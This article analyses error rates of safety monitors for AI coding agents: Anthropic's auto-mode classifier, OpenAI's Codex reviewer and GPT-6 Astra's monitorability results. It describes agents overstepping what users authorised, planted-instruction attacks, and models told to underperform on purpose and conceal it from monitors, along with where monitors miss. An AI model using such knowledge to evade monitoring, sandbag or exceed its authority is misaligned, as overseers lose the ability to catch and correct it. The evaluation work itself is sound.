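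Results like these measure the whole scheme, not just the monitor. If the operators pay for more audits, the scheme stops more violations even though the monitor's scores stay the same, so a scheme's catch rate means little unless its audit budget is also known.

OpenAI's research of 2025 on monitorability found that monitors generally judged a model better when it wrote out more of its reasoning. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did much better than monitors that saw only actions, a pattern that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports again for newer models. The summary score in this work is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

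catch rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

The illustrative monitor would score 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. A monitor that caught 99% of violations and flagged 20% of compliant actions would score the same. The score is useful for tracking changes between models, but operators can't work out a catch rate from it.

Results from the wider literature on AI agents are also hard to average. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026 and records results in incompatible units separately instead of combining them. In one study, runtime monitoring reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%. That figure comes from comparing the agent's actions with and without monitoring, so it also includes any change in the agent's behaviour after a block. The survey rates only six of the 38 studies as having a low risk of bias and 12 as having a high risk.

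### Twenty-three judges and 132 instructions

Ray gave the same test to 23 AI judges, including general models and models trained as guards. The judges scored 132 written instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals an attacker might plant. They received only the instructions, without the agent's actions or the context, which makes the test easier to interpret than a live run but less like a monitor's actual work.

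The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Ray found no judge significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, an open model with an AUC of 0.81. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. But the test was so small that a typical comparison could detect only a difference in AUC of about 0.10 or more.

Ray then calibrated thresholds on half of the violations and tested them on the other half. At a 5% limit on the miss rate, every judge's threshold blocked everything. The next table shows Gemma-2-9B's results at two looser limits.

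| Limit on the miss rate | Measured miss rate | Upper bound on the miss rate | Compliant instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 78% |
| 20% | 13.8% | 26.4% | not compared here |

At the 10% limit, the judge caught almost all violations but blocked more than three-quarters of the ordinary tasks (plausible range 66% to 90%). The small sample made the gate stricter than necessary. With 17 or 18 violations to calibrate on, (n + 1)τ is 1.8 or 1.9, which rounds down to one, so the threshold was set at the lowest-scoring violation. At the 20% limit, the measured miss rate was acceptable, but its upper bound was too high.

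The test had too few violations to show a miss rate below 5%. Even for a judge that caught all 35, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 8%. An upper bound below 5% requires at least 59 violations, all of them caught. Conformal calibration needs only 19 because its guarantee holds on average, while this bound is meant to hold for the particular threshold the operators chose.

### Anthropic's action classifier

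In 2026, AI companies began publishing error rates for monitors that screen the everyday work of coding agents. These monitors closely resemble trusted monitors, with a separate model that reads each risky action before it takes effect and can block it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on real actions requested by its employees' agents. It measured misses on real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

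| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release a flagged action but can't flag a new one, so it lowers false alarms and may increase misses but can't reduce them. Anthropic accepted nearly three times as many misses on the real cases to cut false alarms by about 95%. OpenAI made a similar choice with an AI code reviewer, accepting somewhat fewer catches because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Catch rates in deployment therefore depend on how many false alarms users will tolerate as well as on what the monitor can detect.

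The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval is wide, at about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic cases is narrower, at 4% to 7%, but those cases may be less like the violations the classifier will encounter. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It may still be too low, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which excludes violations that nobody noticed.

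In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic also included the agent's own messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic included only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest violations but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

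Another test of the same product gave a very different result. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 violations, or 81%, and blocked about 20% of compliant actions. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 74% to 87%, far from the interval for Anthropic's 52 actions, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

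Part of the gap comes from actions that never reach the classifier, because auto mode saves time by letting an agent edit files inside its project without a check. In the categories of action that the classifier does check, the miss rate was still 70%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the test cases, which were deliberately ambiguous. Each rate is valid only for violations like those in its test.

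### People as the comparison

Anthropic later compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who approved or refused an agent's requests during a coding session without being told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

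| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A second reviewer of this kind would add little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if the two had made their errors independently. Blocking every command that either rejected would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

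The study also provides evidence on fatigue, for which Axelsson had to rely on other industries. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Still, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a mistake. People who expect to find violations might also do better than people trying to finish a coding task. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier on the testers' ordinary requests, so the 89% can't be paired with the 0.4% from the earlier test.

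Rates per session can look alarming beside rates per action. One of Anthropic's customers, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would alone produce that result if every session sent 26 compliant actions to the classifier. Some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct, so this calculation doesn't give its actual false-alarm rate.

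### OpenAI's reviewer

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent acts freely inside a sandbox, and a separate model reviews its requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

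Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if those users were right. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that a user's approval is weak evidence that a request should be approved.

The reviewer's catch rates come from synthetic cases:

- It denied 90.3% of overeager actions.
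- It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from instructions planted by an outsider.
- It rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the runs in a harder test.

The 99.3% catch rate covers three categories of harm. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that were not serious enough to block. The 96.1% rate counts whole runs, so a harmful run would count as caught even if the only action rejected was harmless.

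Trajectory Labs also tested this reviewer. Planted instructions succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.8% with the reviewer on, a reduction of about 70%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the catch rate of 99.3%, because the attacks were different and the test counted harmful outcomes instead of the reviewer's decisions. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

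None of these figures measures how often the monitors would catch a model working against its operators. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer isn't protection against scheming, because a scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### GPT-6 Astra and the age of a catch rate

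A change that OpenAI reported in September 2026 suggests that operators can't apply the older catch rates to current models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, the new model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the model before it.

OpenAI compared monitors that read only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. On average across OpenAI's standard tests, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from reasoning alone and from reasoning and actions together, at most output lengths, but easier to monitor from actions alone. Much of the decline in monitorability came from Astra writing less reasoning and leaving out evidence that a monitor needs. Some of the improvement in action monitoring is less reassuring, because in one test Astra had concealed a forbidden task less skilfully than Sol.

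The catch rates in the system card depend heavily on the type of violation. When OpenAI instructed Astra to take plainly incriminating actions, a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught every case. When OpenAI instructed Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose, the first layer of its production monitor caught almost none of these answers, and it did no better with Sol. A deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

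The catch rate can also change greatly when the monitored model changes, even if the monitor's task stays the same. OpenAI told two models, Sol and Astra, to underperform on a set of questions and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's cases and fewer than 11% of Astra's. In earlier research, OpenAI had concluded that models' control over their written reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. For passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Sol followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 16% of the time, compared with 61% for Astra.

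These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they measure ability more than inclination. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol. When it reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Fewer flags could mean fewer violations or a lower catch rate. If both models committed the same number of violations and no flags were false, the catch rate must have fallen by more than half, for example from 80% to 37%. A fall that large seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting stored data, but the flag counts don't rule out a smaller one. AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitors, but AISI didn't test evasion directly and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

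Both targets and monitors have changed. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk. When Anthropic gave its classifier more information about the systems it protects, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. A current monitor might therefore do better or worse against a current target than monitors did in the 2023 to 2025 evaluations. Operators who replace either model have to measure the catch rate again, using violations that the current target produces.
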